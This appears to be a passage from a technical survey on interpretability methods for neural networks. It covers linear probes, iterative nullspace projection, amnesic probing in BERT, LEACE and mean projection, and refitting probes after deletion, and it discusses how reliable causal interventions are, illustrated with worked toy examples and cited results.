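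Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap between the features a single probe relies on and those that affect the model's answers. The probe predicts whether factual statements are true from a layer of Gemma 2 9B while the model judges them after being instructed to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer into features, then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

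Some of this difference arises because Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Features that only the probe gives weight to therefore still affect the model, but a feature's weight in a probe is a poor guide to its effect.

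### Erasing a property step by step

If a network needs a feature, erasing it should harm the network's performance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a common method for this, iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe for the property, and let ŵ be its direction, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along that direction: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.
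3. Train a new probe on the altered representations.
4. Repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common value.

A probe's nullspace is the set of representations for which its weights produce a score of zero. When the procedure ends, the representations lie in the nullspace of every probe it trained. If the property has many values, each probe has a direction for each value, and each round removes all of that probe's directions.

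In a test on word embeddings, a linear classifier could initially separate male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a probe with one hidden layer still scored 85.0%. The method erases only what linear probes can read, so the later layers of a network, which are nonlinear, may still be able to use the information that remains.

### Amnesic probing

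Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the method to BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. These are some of their results for the last layer, where BERT normally predicts about 94% of words correctly because it can see them in the input:

| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | Word prediction after random deletion |
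|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could read where phrases start from BERT's final layer, but erasing this information did not harm the model's predictions. BERT may have used the information in earlier layers and then carried it to the end. Across all six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

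They then erased a property at one layer and probed for it at every later layer. When BERT could see the words, information about part of speech largely returned after erasure in the first seven layers, and later probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. After erasure in the upper layers, they scored 17 to 46 points below normal. The early layers mattered more when BERT had to predict a hidden word. After erasure at layer 2, no later probe scored above about 42%.

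This recovery is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the erased layer still contained nonlinear traces of the property. Later layers could turn these traces back into a linear form, or infer a word's part of speech from its neighbours. The recovery curve therefore measures how well the rest of the network can make the property linearly readable again.

Elazar and colleagues also measured how erasure at each layer affected the final word prediction. For hidden words, erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. For visible words, probes read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing it did the most damage at layer 11, a loss of 41 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues had proposed, in which BERT handles parts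 of speech early.

Some of these erasures removed most of the vector. Erasing grammatical dependencies at BERT's last layer, for example, meant removing 738 of the vector's 768 directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that for two of three properties, deleting the same number of random directions did more harm than the erasure.

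Two later tests used methods that remove fewer directions. For each value of a property, mean projection removes the direction between the average representation for that value and the average for all the others. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property. For dependencies, both needed to remove only 41 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94% to 79% with mean projection and to 87% with LEACE, while removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use this information, but much less than the original fall to 7% suggested.

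### Refitting the probe after a deletion

Many studies delete only the direction of a single probe. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* did this and found effects that were weak or similar to those of random deletions. It reasonably concluded that probe directions have no special causal role in the model. The model may still use the property, however, since the deletion may not have removed it.

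Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked this by training a new probe after each deletion. The experiments used five kinds of four-layer network, including transformers and Mamba, on three sequence-tracking tasks: reporting whether the number of 1s so far was odd (parity), the combined effect of a series of reorderings of three items, and how deeply a bracket was nested. After one direction was deleted, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs.

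Deleting a probe's direction can have a large effect on the network or none, and neither result shows whether the network needs the feature. Suppose a layer stores a feature y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. If the later layers use the first copy, the network's accuracy collapses even though the layer still contains y. If they use the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on y.

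A probe that weighted both copies equally would avoid the problem here, because deleting its direction would leave (0, 0). But the problem can return when the copies have different scales. Jiang standardised each coordinate before training and converted the probe's weights back afterwards. Suppose the layer holds (3y, y). Standardising makes the two coordinates identical, so the probe weights them equally. Converting back divides the first weight by 3, which gives a direction proportional to (1, 3). Deleting that direction leaves (2.4y, −0.8y), from which a new probe can read y without error.

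Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection and compared the damage with that from a random subspace, meaning an equal number of randomly chosen directions. The measure was

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

A relative loss of 0.71 lowers a network's accuracy from 100% to 64.5% on a task where chance is 50%. On parity and reordering, deleting one direction caused a relative loss of less than 0.05 in the small networks. Iterative projection caused losses of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while removing random subspaces caused losses of at most 0.04.

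Two pretrained models, fine-tuned on parity, gave similar results. The relative loss was 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with less than 0.03 when random subspaces of the same size were erased. Jiang erased at most 256 of the 768 directions, so the erasure was not always complete. New probes still averaged 54% on Pythia and 64% on Mamba, so complete linear erasure might have caused a larger loss. The results also varied widely between the four runs of each model. On the bracket task, Pythia's loss of 0.92 is harder to interpret because erasing random subspaces caused a loss of 0.42. Mean projection or LEACE might give a cleaner test because they remove far fewer directions.

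### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

Jiang also deleted one probe direction at each layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on the bracket task. The layer where the probe performed best was several blocks above the layer where deletion did the most damage.

| Model | Most readable layer | Relative loss there | Most damaging layer | Relative loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 0.19 | 7 | 0.30 |
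| Pythia-410M | 22 | 0.04 | 9 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.46 |

In Mamba, the damage from deletion almost disappeared over the last four blocks, while probe accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the last layer's importance depending on which of the two measures they used.

By Jiang's own argument, these deletions measure how fragile a layer is to losing one direction, not whether the network needs the information there. The gap between the peak layers in Pythia-160M is also less clear than it looks, because the probe was already close to its best performance from layer 6 onwards. On parity, both of that model's peaks were at the last layer, although the damage there was small and uncertain. The results are good evidence that the two curves can differ, but not that networks generally use information several layers before it becomes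 most readable.

### Later layers have less computation after them

An intervention at a late layer passes through fewer steps before the output, and this alone can change the result. Jiang copied the vector at one position from one run of Mamba into another run. When Jiang did this at the last layer, the model's answer at that position always followed the copied vector, because only the output step remained. This would happen regardless of how the layer coded its information.

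The remaining computation is a particular problem for studies of how features combine. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder features for each prompt, removed different subsets of them from one layer, and recorded a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct name. They calculated the share of the variance in that behaviour that no sum of separate feature effects can explain.

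Suppose a behaviour depends on only two features, and is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction is −0.25 with neither feature, 0.25 with either one and 0.75 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, so the average squared error is 0.0625. The behaviour's variance is 0.1875, so the additive prediction leaves one third of it unexplained.

This unexplained share fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. In Mistral 7B, for a task that involves copying a name, it went from 0.18 at layer 8 to 0.02 at layer 24. When Ma and colleagues randomly mixed the 16 contributions into 16 others that had the same total and occupied the same directions, the unexplained share also fell in eight of nine comparisons. Much of the trend may therefore come from the shorter path to the output rather than from features becoming more independent with depth. Ma and colleagues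 prove that if the rest of the network acts linearly on the altered representations, apart from a constant, the unexplained share is exactly zero for any choice of features.

This confound can even hide joint coding. For example, a network that detects red squares might represent colour and shape separately in an early layer and have a unit in a later layer that responds only to red squares. If the output depends linearly on that unit, removing "red" and "square" at the early layer gives an unexplained share of one third, as in the example above. At the later layer the share is zero, so the effects look simplest where the network has already combined the features.

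The unexplained share also depends on how much of each contribution is removed. When Ma and colleagues removed only half, it fell in eight of nine settings, because smaller changes have more nearly linear effects. If the selected features make up a smaller part of the residual stream in later layers, their effects could look more additive for that reason alone.

The random mixtures can serve as a correction for depth. The original features had a lower unexplained share than the mixtures in all 33 comparisons across models, behaviours and layers, so the choice of features matters within a layer. Tracking the ratio of the two shares would be more informative about depth than tracking either share alone.

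### An intervention test of integration

Integration in the strong sense requires the network to use a joint code. Lampinen and colleagues steered known features, Wu and colleagues steered across languages, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled synergistic heads. These interventions all changed behaviour, but none changed only an interaction term.

An intervention test would change one feature inside the supposed joint code, then check that every behaviour that depends on the combination changes and unrelated behaviour does not. Suppose a network has to say whether an item is a "match" (a red square or a blue circle), sort it into one of two bins by the same rule, and report its size. One layer holds three numbers: c for colour, s for shape, and their product cs. Finding cs there does not show that the network uses it, because an ordinary nonlinear step can produce it as a by-product.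 Later layers might ignore it and work out the match again from c and s. The table shows how altering the representation of a red square would affect the match and bin answers.

| Numbers changed | If later layers use cs | If later layers recompute the match from c and s |
|---|---|---|
| c and cs, as for a real blue square | Both answers change | Both answers change |
| cs only | Both answers change | Neither changes |
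| c only | Neither changes | Both answers change |

The reported size should stay the same throughout. Only the first row, which corresponds to replacing a whole representation with one from a blue square, fails to distinguish the two networks. If changing cs altered only one of the two matching answers, the network would have a joint code for one purpose but not a unified representation.

Erasure can also test a joint code, but only if the label is the combination of colour and shape. In the crossed grid from earlier, a linear probe for colour performs at chance, so iterative projection would stop before removing anything. If the label is "match", the method deletes the number cs, and no probe of any kind could then recover colour, while shape would stay intact. In the plain grid, a linear probe cannot read "match", so the method would have nothing to delete.

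Any such test requires checking that the intervention worked as intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score this with separately trained probes. Completeness (C) measures how fully the target property has changed, and selectivity (S) measures how well other properties have stayed the same. Reliability is

2CS / (C + S)

An intervention that changes the target completely but has a selectivity of only 0.5 scores 0.67, and one that leaves the target unchanged scores 0.

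One study tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". Changing the subject from singular to plural was more reliable than erasing its number, but no method was reliable at every layer. Linear methods worked better in later layers, and nonlinear ones in early and middle layers. So if a linear intervention has a larger effect in deeper layers, part of the reason may be that the method works better there. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* has since applied the same scores to Llama 3 8B and reports perfect completeness for its own method.

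The most informative rows of the table put the network in states that no real input produces. For example, changing cs alone can give a layer with c = 1, s = 1 and cs = −1. Later layers might then respond in ways that reveal little about normal operation. Making the change in small steps, and comparing it with random changes of the same size, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Nonlinear traces and unused pathways

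Erasing a feature may have no effect on a network's behavior because nonlinear traces of the feature remain. In one of Jiang's Mamba runs on parity, erasing 23 directions reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51%, about chance, yet the network still solved the task as well as before. It may have used a nonlinear trace, or information that the erasure at that layer didn't remove. When a researcher disables one component, others can also take over its function.

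An intervention can also succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when a researcher copies the value along one direction from one input to another. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 depending on a feature, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the second, but it is always 0 on normal inputs. Input A then gives (1, 0) and input B gives (−1, 0).

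Copying A's value along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 into B changes B's value along that direction from −1/√2 to 1/√2. This adds √2 times the direction, or (1, 1), to B, which moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now active, so the output can change as if the feature had changed. The diagonal therefore appears to carry a feature that the network uses, although it only combines a coordinate the network ignores with one that is normally inactive.

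Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a language model that had to identify who receives something in a sentence. A direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to control the answer, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that interventions on the residual stream are less prone to the problem, and they present a direction there that passed further checks of how the model uses it. In the two-coordinate example, changing each coordinate separately would expose the illusion, because only one coordinate tracks the feature and only the other affects the output.
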